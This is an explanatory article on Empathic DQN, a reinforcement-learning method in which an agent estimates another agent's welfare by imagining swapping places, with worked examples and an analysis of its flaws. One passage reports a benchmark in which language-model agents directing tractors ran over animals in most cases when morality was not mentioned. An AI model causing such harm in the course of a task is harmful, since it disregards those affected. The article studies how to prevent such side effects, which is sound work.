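# Self-substitution empathy in deep Q-learning agents

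## Deep Q-learning and the problem of harm to others

Self-substitution empathy is a technique in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards and penalties. An agent using it estimates how well another agent is doing by calculating what the situation would be worth to itself if the two changed places. *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman, 2019) built the idea into an algorithm called Empathic DQN, which is intended to keep a goal-driven agent from harming people, animals or machines whose rewards it does not know. The algorithm extends the deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that predicts how much reward each available action will bring in the long run. An agent normally uses those predictions to choose its own actions. Empathic DQN also uses them to estimate how well another agent is doing, so the quality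 of that estimate depends on what the network has learned and how it was trained.

### States, rewards and Q-values

Reinforcement learning divides a task into steps. At each step the agent is in some state *s*, which contains the information it has about its situation. It takes an action *a*, receives a number *r* as its reward, and arrives in a new state *s′*. The designer decides what earns reward. The agent's objective is to maximize its total reward over time, but later rewards count for less, because each step of delay multiplies a reward by the discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1. The Q-value of an action, written Q(s, a), is the discounted total the agent can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and acts as well as possible afterwards.

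Suppose a cleaning robot is two squares from its charging dock. Docking earns 10, every other move earns 0, and γ is 0.9. If the robot drives straight ahead, it docks on the second move, so the reward is discounted once and the Q-value of "ahead" is 0.9 × 10 = 9. If it steps aside first and reaches the dock in four moves, the reward is discounted three times and the Q-value of "aside" is 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29. An agent that picks the highest Q-value drives straight ahead.

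The Q-values of neighbouring states are related. One square from the dock, the best action is worth 10. Two squares away, "ahead" is worth its immediate reward of 0 plus 0.9 times 10, which is 9. In general, Q(s, a) equals the immediate reward plus γ times the best Q-value in the next state, averaged over the possible next states when the outcome is random. This identity, the Bellman equation, lets an agent learn from single steps without waiting for the task to end.

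### How a deep Q-network learns

In a small room, the agent could keep its Q-values in a table. A video game has far too many states for that, so a neural network replaces the table. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained such networks on the screen images of seven Atari games, with changes in the score as reward. Their method outperformed all earlier approaches on six of the games and a human expert on three. The network takes a state as input and outputs the Q-values of all actions in a single pass.

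Training alternates between acting and correcting. Most of the time the agent takes the action with the highest predicted value, but with a small probability ε (epsilon) it acts at random. Without the random moves it would rarely try actions that its early, poor estimates happen to rank low. Mnih and colleagues lowered ε from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames. After each step the agent stores the state, action, reward and next state in a replay memory. It then draws a random batch of stored steps and computes a target for each:

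y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state. If the episode ended at that step, the target is *r*. Training then adjusts the network's weights slightly to reduce the squared difference between the target and the network's prediction.

In the example, an untrained network might value "ahead" at 5 and the best action one square further on at 8. The target is then 0 + 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, and the update moves the prediction from 5 part of the way toward 7.2. The correct value is 9, which the target reaches only when the next square's estimate has risen from 8 to 10, so information about a distant reward takes many updates to reach earlier states.

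This kind of learning is prone to instability because consecutive steps resemble one another and the agent's current behaviour determines what it sees next. Mnih and colleagues explain that if the preferred action switches from left to right, the training data switches sides too, and the resulting feedback can trap the network in a poor solution or make its estimates diverge. Training on random samples from a long replay memory reduces this problem. Another difficulty is that the target contains the network's own predictions, so every correction also changes the target. Bussmann and colleagues therefore compute targets with a target network, a separate copy that they update only every 10,000 steps.

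The network is trained only on rewards that the agent itself received, but it will output a value estimate for any state in the right format, including one the agent has never occupied. Empathic DQN depends on this, though training doesn't guarantee that the estimate is accurate.

### Side effects

If a cat is now on the square between the robot and the dock, "ahead" is still worth 9 and "aside" is still worth 7.29, so the robot drives over the cat. The robot is rewarded only for docking, so harm to the cat doesn't affect any Q-value, but the detour has a lower Q-value because it delays the reward.

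*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) named this the problem of negative side effects. Its standard example is a robot that is rewarded only for moving a box across a room and probably knocks over a vase on the way. Bussmann and colleagues use a cleaning robot whose designer rewards a clean room but forgets to specify that the robot should not vacuum the cat. The designer wanted the robot to do the task "subject to common-sense constraints on the environment", as Amodei and colleagues put it, but the reward function included only the task.

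A designer who anticipates the cat can add a penalty for hitting it. In the example, any penalty above 1.71 is enough because it lowers the value of "ahead" below 7.29. But the designer would also have to anticipate every other harm the agent could cause. Saisubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, argue that designers cannot feasibly anticipate every side effect and encode it accurately at design time. They cite a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida that ran over animal faeces and continued its cycle, smearing the mess around the house.

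The designer must also set a penalty for each item on the list. If the detour around the cat took six moves instead of four, a penalty of 1.71 would no longer protect the cat, and the designer would need about 3.1. A penalty large enough for every conceivable detour might stop the robot from moving whenever a cat could wander into its path.

Two broader remedies existed by 2019. One penalizes changes to the environment in general. Amodei and colleagues reasoned that knocking over furniture is probably bad whatever the task, so it seems worth tackling the problem once for all tasks. The other remedy uses human feedback to teach the agent what people want, which takes up human time. Neither singles out effects on other agents, and Bussmann and colleagues offered their method as a complement to both.

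*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the cat case with large language models. Nine models directed tractors in a simulated corn harvest, with animals, hay bales and rocks in the way. Hitting a rock used 10 units of fuel, and the models avoided almost all the rocks. Driving over an animal carried no fuel penalty, while swerving usually used 2 units. When the instructions didn't mention morality, all six reasoning models killed animals in more than 84% of cases. When the instructions listed moral conduct among the scored criteria, five of the six did so in under 6%. These models are only partly comparable to a DQN, because they chose from a written menu and had not learned from the harvest's rewards. Still, a general instruction prevented much of the harm that would otherwise have to be discouraged by a list of penalties. The effect was not robust, as adding four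 lines about how the tractor drives raised one model's kill rate from 4% to 39%.

### The 2019 proposal

Bussmann, then at the University of Amsterdam, Heinerman of VU University Amsterdam and Lehman of Uber AI Labs presented Empathic DQN at an AI safety workshop held alongside the IJCAI conference in Macao in August 2019. dblp's *AISafety@IJCAI 2019* page lists it among the posters. They start from the idea that people often understand others by generalizing from their own experience. For example, we fear for a tightrope walker because we would be afraid in the same position. Bussmann and colleagues assume that some rewards similarly carry over between agents, especially the negative rewards of physical harm. If a robot has learned that falls damage it, a fall is probably bad for most other things with bodies. The agent therefore estimates the value of the other agent's position as if it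 were in that position itself, and gives this estimate some weight in its decisions. They describe this as loosely inspired by the golden rule, "Do unto others as you would have them do unto you", which has well-known weaknesses when tastes differ.

The method requires little information about the other agent, which need not learn or be a computer program, and whose rewards can remain unknown. But it must assume that an agent can validly project its own rewards onto the other. The authors present this projection as a prior, a first guess to use until something better is available, for instance when a robot meets a new kind of agent. They describe their experiments as a proof of concept. The method is also narrower than a general penalty on impact. It concerns harm to other agents, so it gives the robot no reason to spare the vase.

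Empathic DQN separately estimates how good the other agent's situation is ("empathy") and sets how much that estimate changes the learning agent's behaviour ("ethics"). The selfishness weight β (beta) controls the second part. At β = 1 the agent is an ordinary DQN that ignores the other agent, and at β = 0 it pursues only what it estimates the other agent's reward to be. An agent can therefore do harm because β is high, even if its estimate is accurate, or because its estimate is bad, even if β is low, and these problems have different remedies.

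Experiments with physical robots show that predicting how another agent will fare does not determine whether a robot helps or harms it. *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016) used two small humanoid robots, one standing in for a human, in an arena with two floor buttons. Only the other robot, the assistant, had the information about which button was correct. About once a second, it predicted where both robots would end up under each of five possible actions and scored the outcome separately for itself and for the "human". When the assistant ranked actions by the human's score, it waved its arms to redirect a human heading for the wrong button. When it used the same predictions but ranked actions by its own score, it went to the correct button itself, whatever the human was doing. When the human's score was negated, it lured the human away from the correct button.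 Vanderelst and Winfield changed one line of code between the three versions. Empathic DQN rules out the hostile setting by limiting β to between 0 and 1, but that limit only governs how the agent mixes its own reward with its estimate of the other agent's welfare, and an accurate estimate would be just as useful to a machine built to reduce that welfare.

### Forerunners

The button experiment grew out of earlier work, which Bussmann and colleagues cite as a precedent. In *Towards an ethical robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) gave a small wheeled robot an internal simulator to predict the consequences of its possible actions for itself and for a second robot playing the human. In their worked example, both are heading for a hole, and each outcome gets a danger score from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal). If the robot stands still or turns left, it scores 0 and the human scores 10. If it turns right,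 it bumps into the human at low speed, which scores 4 for each of them and keeps the human out of the hole. The robot looks after itself when all its actions are equally safe for the human. Otherwise it takes the action least dangerous for the human, which here is the collision.

With real robots and a virtual hole, the rescue worked every time when there was one "human" to save, but less often with two. Winfield (2014), in *on internal models part 2 ethical robot*, reports that in 33 runs the robot saved one of the two 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times, although it had time to save one. In the failures, it kept switching between them until it was too late to save either. Winfield and colleagues decided in advance how bad a hole is for a human, whereas Empathic DQN uses a DQN, which learns the value of a situation from its own rewards.

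An agent can also learn another's values by observation. Potapov and Rodionov (2013), in *Universal Empathy and Ethical Bias for Artificial General Intelligence*, placed two agents in a small artificial environment where the actions of both determined the next state. The empathic agent had to maximize the sum of both agents' rewards but received only its own. It repeated one action in a given state for some time, counted how often that state recurred, and then did the same with the other actions. The other agent seeks states that give it high rewards, so if a state recurs more often under one action, this suggests that the other agent does better when the empathic agent takes that action there. The empathic agent used these relative frequencies in place of the other agent's Q-values and added them to its own reward. In these tests, the other agent received almost as much reward as it did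 when the empathic agent was given the other agent's true rewards directly.

Bussmann and colleagues do not cite this work, and they write that they know of no earlier reinforcement learning design inspired by the golden rule. That statement is compatible with Potapov and Rodionov's work, which never assumes that the other agent is like the observer. Their method instead requires that the other agent pursue its goals competently and that the observer see it in the same states many times. The movements of a cat that wanders at random, like the one in the Empathic DQN experiments, would reveal nothing about its preferences. A robot that has learned how bad a collision is for itself could still use that to guess what the cat prefers.

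## How the agent builds and values the swapped state

Empathic DQN trains two neural networks. The self-centred network, Q, is an ordinary DQN that learns only from the agent's own rewards. The empathic network, Q_emp, chooses the agent's actions. Training Q_emp requires an estimate of how well the other agent is doing, which Q provides.

### From a view of the room to a value

In the experiment with the robot and the cat, the robot's input is a square of 5 × 5 cells with the robot at the centre. Bussmann and colleagues encode the robot as 1, the cat as −1 and bare floor as 0, and give the network the 25 numbers as one list. The estimate takes five steps:

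1. Find the closest other agent.
2. Exchange the two positions, so that the robot stands where the cat was and the cat stands where the robot was. This imagined arrangement is the swapped state.
3. Redraw the 5 × 5 field around the robot's new position.
4. Feed the redrawn field to the self-centred network, which outputs a Q-value for each of the five actions (up, down, left, right and staying put).
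5. Take the highest of these Q-values. This is the surrogate value, the agent's estimate of how good the other agent's situation is.

In symbols, with s^emp for the swapped state, the surrogate value is

max Q(s^emp, a′)

where the maximum is over the actions a′.

The paper's prose mistakenly gives the surrogate value as the "argmax" of the Q-values, which is the action with the highest value, not the value itself. If "down" is worth 8 and every other action is worth less, the argmax is "down" and the maximum is 8. The agent needs a number to average with its own value, and the paper's pseudocode correctly uses the maximum.

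The program builds the swapped state right after each move and stores it in the replay memory with the rest of the record. It computes the surrogate value each time training draws that record, using the target network's current weights. The estimate for a stored swapped state therefore changes as the self-centred network learns. For example, a robot that hasn't yet learned that a cat can hurt it will also fail to predict danger to the cat.

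### An example with the cat

When agents collide in this room, the one that was above or to the right of the other harms it, a rule that Bussmann and colleagues call somewhat arbitrary. A harmed cat leaves the room, and the episode ends if the robot is harmed. The robot receives a reward of 1 for every step in which it is still operative.

Suppose the robot stands directly above the cat. In its ordinary view, the −1 is in the cell below the centre. In the swapped state, the −1 is in the cell above the centre, because the robot imagines itself below the cat. The robot's real position is safe, but the self-centred network has learned a lower value for the imagined one, because the robot was once hurt below a cat when the cat stepped down.

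If γ is 0.9, a robot that will never come to harm has an expected return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The cat chooses among its five actions at random, so a cat directly above the robot steps down with probability 0.2. If the robot cannot get away first, but will be safe for good if it survives this step, its position is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. The surrogate value is then 8 when the robot is directly above the cat and close to 10 when it is far away, which gives an agent that counts the cat's welfare a reason to keep its distance. These numbers are illustrative because Bussmann and colleagues do not report γ.

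The example assumes that the robot cannot dodge. If it could step aside before the cat moved, stepping aside would be worth nearly 10, and so would the position, because a position's value is that of its best action. The surrogate value would then reflect almost no danger, even though the real cat wanders at random and does not dodge.

The swap also changes the source of the danger. The real cat has a robot overhead, so its risk depends on what the robot does next. In the swapped state, the robot has a cat overhead, so the one-in-five chance reflects how cats move. If the robot were about to step down, harm to the cat would be nearly certain, but the surrogate value would still be 8.

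The harm can enter the estimate only after the collision, when the cat has left the room and the robot has no one to swap with. Neither the paper's text nor its pseudocode gives a surrogate value for this case. Zero would be the natural choice, because a harmed robot earns nothing more. Hitting the cat would then lower the surrogate value from 8 to 0. If the program instead went back to counting only the robot's own value, the collision would look like an improvement, because the robot is safer without the cat. In the experiments, agents that gave the cat more weight harmed it less often, which suggests that the program did something closer to using zero.

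### What changes places

Swapping two agents' positions on an empty floor is straightforward. In the second experiment, the agents differ in more than their location, so it is less clear what "swapping places" means.

Here a robot and a human collect batteries. The first battery each agent collects is worth 1.0 to it, and each one after that is worth 0.1 less than the one before. The robot's input represents each agent by the number of batteries it holds. Bussmann and colleagues write that they generate the swapped state as in the cat experiment, where the agents exchange positions, but they don't specify what happens to the battery counts.

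Suppose the robot holds six batteries, the human holds none, and another battery lies next to the human. That battery is worth 1.0 to the human but only 0.4 to the robot. If the robot keeps its own count when it imagines itself in the human's place, the centre of its imagined view shows a 6, and the self-centred network should value picking up the battery at about 0.4. If it takes on the human's count, the centre shows a 0 and the value should be about 1.0. The experiment was meant to show a robot recognizing that the human could benefit more from a battery, so the imagined robot has to take on the human's count. Otherwise, the robot assumes that the human values the battery as little as it does.

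Another problem with the encoding is that bare floor is also 0, so a human without batteries looks exactly like floor in the robot's ordinary view. The robot therefore can't see the human when a battery would be worth most to them. The robot's own 0 causes no confusion because the robot is always at the centre.

A designer has to make a similar choice about every feature in which the two agents differ:

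- **Surroundings:** Floor, walls, batteries and nearby dangers stay with the place. The purpose of the swap is to put the imagined agent among them.
- **Condition:** A battery count or an injury normally travels with the body. But it is part of the other agent's situation, so the imagined agent should take it over.
- **Senses:** Two agents in the same spot may not see equally far. If the imagined agent keeps its own senses, it may react to things that the other agent cannot detect.
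- **Abilities:** In Empathic DQN the imagined agent keeps its own speed and range of moves, because the self-centred network learned its values with them.
- **Tastes:** The imagined agent also keeps its own reward function.

Chen, Fong and Soh (2022), in *MIRROR*, show how a designer can swap the senses as well. Their driving assistant predicts what a human driver will do in fog by reusing the model it learned for its own driving. The assistant's sensors detect cars that the driver cannot see, so the unchanged model would base its predictions on information the driver lacks. The human version of the model therefore includes a filter that can remove objects beyond a certain distance, and training fits this distance to the human's recorded actions.

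Sometimes the representation of the state makes these choices easier. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses a gridworld where a human is stuck in a large vat. A robot that enters a vat cannot get out until the episode ends. The input covers the whole 7 × 5 grid in three layers, one for objects, one for the robot's position and one for the human's. Swapping the two position layers would put the imagined robot in the vat, and therefore in the human's condition. The field of view would not need redrawing, because the robot always sees the entire grid.

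*Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (Albarracin, Pae and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that give weight to each other's payoffs in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where the swap is simpler still. The state is the pair of moves from the current round, so reversing the pair gives the partner's side of the game. For example, if the agent cooperates and its partner defects, the agent gets 0 and the partner gets 5.

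*Combining Theory of Mind and Kindness for Self-Supervised Human-AI Alignment* (Hewson, 2024) proposes that a language model in a conversation could take the other person's perspective by switching the name labels on the messages. Both sides see the same messages, so the model doesn't have to reconstruct a hidden view. But Hewson has not tested the proposal, which also assumes that the other person's state and relevant rewards are confined to the conversation. Switching the labels would not give the model any information about the person's health or job, for example, unless these had come up.

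### Seeing the other agent's surroundings

Bussmann and colleagues hand-coded the parts of the method that people would call imagination. They gave the program a way to recognize other agents and a routine that makes the swap. The program can also read the cells around the other agent when that agent is out of the robot's view, which they acknowledge "requires omniscience".

In the cat experiment, this omniscience makes little difference. With one cat on an otherwise empty floor, the swapped view is the ordinary view with the cat's mark reflected through the centre. If the cat is too far away for the robot to see, the robot is also outside the cat's 5 × 5 field, and both fields contain only bare floor. Walls could make the two views differ, but the paper's encoding has no symbol for them.

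The battery experiment depends on it much more. When the human is two cells to the right of the robot, 10 of the 25 cells around the human are outside the robot's view, and this rises to 16 when the human is in a corner of the view. A battery in any of these cells could change the value of the human's position, but a robot with only its own sensors would not detect the battery.

The program needs the hidden cells only to train the empathic network. That network chooses actions from the ordinary view, so a robot that has finished training needs neither the hidden cells nor the swap. The hidden cells are easy to get in a simulator, where the program has access to every position, but much harder to get for a robot that keeps learning in someone's house.

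### Can an agent learn to make the swap?

Bussmann and colleagues call the requirement "onerous" and suggest replacing the hand-coded parts with learned ones. An object-detection model could find the other agents. A world model could then swap the agent's location with another's and generate the view from the new position. A world model is a network that learns to predict how the environment changes and what the agent will observe.

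Some later work on empathic agents still relies on information given to the agent. In *BrainCog* (2022), a software platform for brain-inspired AI, an agent infers what another agent observes by moving its own observation to the other's position, which assumes that the inferring agent knows the environment. In the vat experiments by Tong and colleagues, the environment supplies the other agent's state at every step. *EMOTE* (Senadeera, Karimpanal George and colleagues, 2023) trains a network to transform the other agent's state before the learning agent values it, for instance by swapping the colours of pellets, but it assumes access to the other agent's observations.

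Robotics researchers have made more progress on generating the view itself. In *Visual Perspective Taking for Opponent Behavior Modeling*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) trained a small wheeled robot to hide in a game of hide-and-seek. The robot used its initial view and a planned route to generate a map of what the seeker would be able to see up to 100 steps, or about 25 seconds, later. A second network used this map to predict whether the seeker would catch the hider, with 88% accuracy. Training required 1,000 recorded runs that included the seeker's real views, and such views would be hard to get from an animal such as a cat. The hider also used the predictions only to get away from the seeker.

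*Latent Emission-Augmented Perspective-Taking (LEAPT) for Human-Robot Interaction* (Chen, Lim and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that comes closer to what Empathic DQN would need. In one task, a robot is holding part of a table and cannot see the peg and hole, though its human partner may. The system generates several complete versions of the scene that fit the robot's limited view, then renders each from the human's position. The rendering network learns from the robot's own positions and views, and the system later gives it the human's position instead.

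Two difficulties in rendering a human's view from a robot's would also affect a learned swap for Empathic DQN. First, a network meant to render the human's view directly from the robot's internal state ignored the human's position, because the internal state alone had been enough to reproduce the robot's own view during training. Second, a standard world model filled hidden areas with blurred averages of its training images. If a hidden cell contains either a battery or bare floor, the average is a faint battery, which never occurs and whose value the self-centred network has not learned. An agent could instead generate several definite scenes, as LEAPT does, and average their surrogate values. However, LEAPT must be told where the human is, and its training requires complete views of the scene.

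Recent video models can generate several agents' views together. The model in *Multi-Agent Egocentric World Model with Fine-Grained Embodied Interaction* (Chung, Jin and colleagues, 2026) produces matching first-person videos for two people in the same room, so if one of them moves a frying pan, it should also move in the other's view. It needs each person's first video frame and body movements, and earlier observations from both, but a household robot would not normally have a cat's first-person video. *OverSeer* (2026) adds fixed cameras during training so that the model learns what happens outside the agents' views.

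These systems predict what another agent will see, and LEAPT also predicts what a person believes. None of them feeds the predicted view into the robot's own value network to estimate how well the other agent is doing. Nobody appears to have built the learned swap that Bussmann and colleagues had in mind.

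## How the estimate enters the agent's decisions

The surrogate value affects behaviour only through training. The program mixes it with the agent's own value in proportions set by the selfishness weight β, and the empathic network learns to predict this mixture.

### The algorithm

The program starts with an empty replay memory, the self-centred network Q, the target network Q̂ (a copy of Q) and the empathic network Q_emp. It then repeats the following steps, in which s^emp is the swapped version of the next state s′:

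1. With probability ε, take a random action. Otherwise take the action *a* with the highest Q_emp(s, a).
2. Observe the reward *r* and the next state s′, and build s^emp.
3. Store s, a, r, s′ and s^emp in the replay memory.
4. Draw a random batch of stored steps and compute the self-centred target for each: y = r + γ max Q̂(s′, a′)
5. Adjust Q to reduce the squared difference between y and Q(s, a).
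6. Compute the empathic target for each: y_emp = β y + (1 − β) γ max Q̂(s^emp, a′)
7. Adjust Q_emp to reduce the squared difference between y_emp and Q_emp(s, a).
8. Every 10,000 steps, copy the weights of Q into Q̂.

Bussmann and colleagues use batches of 32 steps and a memory of the last 500,000. They lower ε from 1 to 0.01 over the first million steps.

Suppose the robot can either stay directly above the cat or step away from it. Both actions earn a reward of 1 and lead to a state worth 10 to the robot, so y is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 for both. The surrogate value is 8 if the robot stays and 10 if it steps away. With β = 0.5, the empathic target is 5 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 8 = 8.6 for staying and 5 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 10 = 9.5 for stepping away. The robot therefore steps away, whereas an ordinary DQN would value both actions equally.

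The printed pseudocode has no rule for the end of an episode, where ordinary DQN uses *r* alone as the target. The program must have had one, because a robot hit by the cat receives no penalty and loses only its later rewards, so without the rule the robot could not have learned that collisions are bad for it. The pseudocode is probably a shortened version of the program.

### Why there are two networks

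Q has to learn from the robot's own reward alone, because the surrogate value is meant to measure how good the cat's place is for whoever occupies it. If a single network both chose the actions and supplied the surrogate value, its value for the cat's place would already include concern for the other agent, the robot, so some of the weight the designer gave to the cat would go back to the robot.

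It is less obvious why the agent needs Q_emp. When training has converged, Q_emp should satisfy

Q_emp(s, a) = β Q(s, a) + (1 − β) γ E[max Q(s^emp, a′)]

where E stands for the average over the possible next states. A program could calculate the right-hand side from Q whenever it had to make a decision. But it would then have to predict where both agents would be after each possible action, and make the swap for each prediction. Q_emp learns the average from experience, so the agent can act without predicting anything. The drawback is that training builds β into the weights of Q_emp, and a designer who wants a less selfish robot has to train that network again. Training a separate network on the surrogate part alone would avoid this, because the program could then mix the two predictions with any β.

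Q learns from actions that Q_emp selected. Q-learning allows this because its target assumes the best next action, whatever the agent actually does. "Best" here means best for the robot, so Q(s, a) is the value of taking action *a* and behaving selfishly from then on. Q_emp inherits this assumption of selfish behavior, even though the robot will continue to take the cat into account.

Bussmann and colleagues write that their approach can be seen as maximizing an estimate of both agents' combined rewards, which they call a utilitarian ethic. An agent that did so exactly, with equal weights, would use the target

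y_sum = r + r_other + γ max Q_sum(s′, a′)

where r_other is what the other agent receives on the same step and Q_sum is the network being trained. The empathic target has no r_other, and it takes its future values from Q instead of from Q_emp. The paper does not discuss either difference, but both have consequences that one can work out from the formula.

### The missing immediate reward

In the empathic target, the robot's own part includes the reward *r* it has just received, but the other agent's part includes only the reward that agent can still expect after the step.

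Empathic DQN counts a reward that the other agent can still earn after the current step, but not one it earns during that step. Suppose the last battery lies next to a human who has none and who will pick it up on this step unless the robot does. If the robot takes the battery, the human can't earn anything and the surrogate value is 0. If the robot leaves it, the human earns 1.0, but the surrogate value is still 0 because the program builds the swapped state after the human has picked up the battery. The robot therefore gets no credit for leaving it. If the human is slower and is still standing next to the battery after the step, the surrogate value is 1.0 and the robot does get credit.

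The estimate can miss brief harms in the same way. If a collision reduced its victim's reward by 10 points but had no later effects, the swapped state after the collision would look normal. The robot would have a reason to stay out of positions where a collision was likely, but no reason to avoid the collision itself. This problem doesn't arise in the cat experiment, where harm removes all later rewards.

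The omission is understandable, because the learning agent cannot observe the other agent's reward. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, include it by adding the other agents' rewards to the learning agent's own at every step, each multiplied by a "caring coefficient" that the designer sets for that agent. However, they assume that the learning agent knows which reward functions the others might have and how probable each one is. An extension closer to Empathic DQN would train another network to predict the learning agent's own reward for a single step, then apply it to a version of that step with the two agents swapped. This would need no further information about the other agent's goals, but it would still assume that the other agent's rewards resemble the learning agent's.

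### Looking one step ahead

Suppose a cat is shut in a cupboard and the robot can open the door. The cat's position has a value of 0 while the door is closed and 10 once it is open. If β is 0.5, a robot already at the door gets a credit of 0.5 × 0.9 × 10 = 4.5 for opening it, so it will open the door unless it loses too much reward by doing so.

Suppose the robot has to take two steps to reach the door. After the first step the cat is still shut in, and the self-centred network still values the cat's place at 0. It would give a higher value only if the robot had learned, while shut in itself, that someone nearby tends to open the door. Without that experience, the first step earns no credit, and the robot will not set out if it has anything else to do. If Q_emp took its future values from its own estimates, the credit for opening the door would spread back to the earlier steps, as the value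 of docking did from the charging dock. With a reward of 1 for each step the cat is free, the first step would be worth 0.5 × 0.9³ × 10, or about 3.6.

Alamdari and colleagues show that agents trained in this second way can learn to help in ways that take many steps. In their Craft World, a grid based on Minecraft, an agent must collect wood, a hammer and the only key to a factory, make a box there and leave. A second agent then enters to do the same task. When the first agent finishes, it receives an extra reward equal to the second agent's expected return multiplied by a caring coefficient. Ordinary Q-learning passes this reward back through the whole task. With a small coefficient, the agent returned the key on its way out. With larger ones, it also carried spare materials to the factory and left the key near the door where the second agent would enter. However, the first agent had access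 to the second agent's true value function. Senadeera, Karimpanal and colleagues (2022), in *Sympathy-based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, likewise train a network on its own estimates of future value and on rewards inferred from the other agent's behaviour.

The one-step limit matters less when the aim is to avoid harm. Rescuing the cat from the cupboard requires a plan, but the robot can avoid running it over with one good decision at the right moment. Because the robot evaluates its options again at every step, it can roll toward the cat for several steps without any deterrent and still stop before the last one. This fails only if the harm becomes unavoidable earlier, for example because the robot is too heavy to brake in time.

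The formula can also make an agent wait when it should act. Suppose the last battery lies next to both the robot and the human, neither has collected any, and the human is standing still. If the robot takes the battery, its own part of the target is worth β × 1.0 and the human's part is worth 0. If it waits, both of them can still get the battery, so each part contains a future value of 1.0 and the target is

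β × 0.9 + (1 − β) × 0.9 = 0.9

The robot therefore waits for any β below 0.9. It faces the same choice at the next step, so it waits again. The calculation sums what the battery is worth to the robot and what it is worth to the human, but only one of them can have it.

Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, analysed this kind of error in a different setting, where several learners each evaluate one part of a single agent's task. If each learner assumes the agent will then do what is best for that learner's part, the sum of their values is too high wherever they disagree. In their simplest example, the agent can collect one of two rewards, which ends the task, or stay where it is. With two rewards of 10 and γ = 0.9, collecting either is worth 10, but staying appears to be worth 9 + 9 = 18, so the agent stays forever. Laroche and colleagues call such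 states attractors and show that random moves do not solve the problem. In their tests on a simplified Pac-Man, agents with a high γ got stuck this way.

Two agents with separate bodies can often both get what they need, so the error should be less common in Empathic DQN and arise mainly when the agents compete for the same thing. The human in the battery experiment also moves at random, which would soon end a wait like the one above.

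The known remedy is to value each part of the task according to what the agent will actually do next. Russell and Zimdars report in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* that if each learner does this using Sarsa, a variant of Q-learning, the sum of their values leads to the best overall behaviour. The robot's own value would be easy to train this way. The surrogate value is harder to correct because it would have to reflect how well a cat does next to a considerate robot, and the robot has never been in that cat's position.

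### How selfish an agent can be and still refrain from harm

The target also determines how low β must be before the robot spares the cat. Let V be the surrogate value if the robot spares the cat, and assume that it falls to 0 if the robot harms it. Let *g* be the robot's gain, meaning the amount by which harming the cat raises its own Q-value. Sparing the cat then adds (1 − β)γV to the target, while harming it adds βg. The robot refrains when

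(1 − β) γ V > β g

which rearranges to

β < γV / (γV + g)

In the cat experiment, the robot gains from harming the cat because the cat is the only danger in the room. Suppose the robot's own Q-value is 8 if it spares the cat and 10 if it harms it, so that *g* is 2. With V = 8 and γ = 0.9, the threshold for β is 7.2 / 9.2, or about 0.78. At β = 0.5, sparing the cat is worth 4 + 3.6 = 7.6 and harming it is worth 5, so the robot spares it. At β = 0.9, sparing the cat is worth 7.92 and harming it is worth 9, so the robot harms it.

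The table gives the threshold for other cases, again with γ = 0.9.

| Robot's gain from the harm | Threshold if the cat's place is worth 8 | Threshold if it is worth 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| 8 | 0.47 | 0.18 |

In effect, the robot incurs a penalty that grows with what the other agent stands to lose, so it will not cause serious harm for a minor convenience unless β is very high. But the rule also gives less protection to an agent that is already badly off, because the robot estimates that such an agent has less to lose. Both V and *g* are measured in the robot's own rewards, which may be on a different scale from the other agent's.

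Craft World offers a check on this reasoning in a case where both agents' rewards are known. Alamdari and colleagues also ran a version in which the two agents work at the same time. The learning agent loses 1 point by returning the key and saves the other agent 90. The same comparison of gains and losses predicts that it will return the key if its share of the weight is below 90 / 91, or about 0.99, and its behaviour did change at that value. It then behaved the same way until the weights were equal, when it began to let the other agent use the key first, losing 8 points and saving the other 8. Lowering β may therefore have no effect until it crosses a threshold, which depends on the situation.

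The calculation depends on the value the program uses after the harmed cat has left the room. If that value is *w* instead of 0, the deterrent shrinks from γV to γ(V − w). A program that fed the network a view of bare floor would get a *w* of about 10, because an empty room is safe. Harming the cat would then appear to improve its situation, and the robot would do it at any β. The paper does not report *w*, though its results suggest a low value. Bussmann and colleagues announce a public code repository, bartbussmann/EmpathicDQN, and the code for the cat experiment would show which value they used.

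Giving a destroyed agent a value of 0 doesn't suit every task either. It works in the cat room because a robot there earns 1 point for each step it survives, so any living agent has a positive value. In Craft World an agent loses 1 point each step, so every agent still at work would have a negative value. If Empathic DQN assigned 0 to an agent the robot had destroyed, it would rate that agent as better off than a working one. The task's designer would need to give a destroyed agent a lower value than any living one.

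### More than one other agent

Empathic DQN considers only the closest other agent. In a room with several cats, this could remove the deterrent. If the robot hits the nearest cat and that cat leaves the room, the next swapped state puts the robot in the place of a safer cat further away. The collision might then raise the surrogate value from 8 to almost 10, unless the program keeps a record of the harmed cat.

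Bussmann and colleagues suggest two ways to include all the other agents in a decision. The program could calculate a surrogate value for each one and use the average, which they describe as explicitly utilitarian. Or it could use the lowest value, which they say would approximate a utilitarianism focused on suffering. They did not test either method.

Averaging protects each agent less in a larger group. If there are *n* cats and a harmed cat counts as 0, harming one lowers the average by V/n. The threshold in the example is 0.78 for a single cat, 0.55 for one of three, 0.47 for one of four and 0.26 for one of ten. A robot with β = 0.5 would therefore spare a cat in a group of three but run over the same cat in a group of four, although the harm and the gain are the same. Adding the values avoids this, as Alamdari and colleagues do in one version of their method, with a separate coefficient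 for each agent, but the robot's own interests then count for less as the number of others grows.

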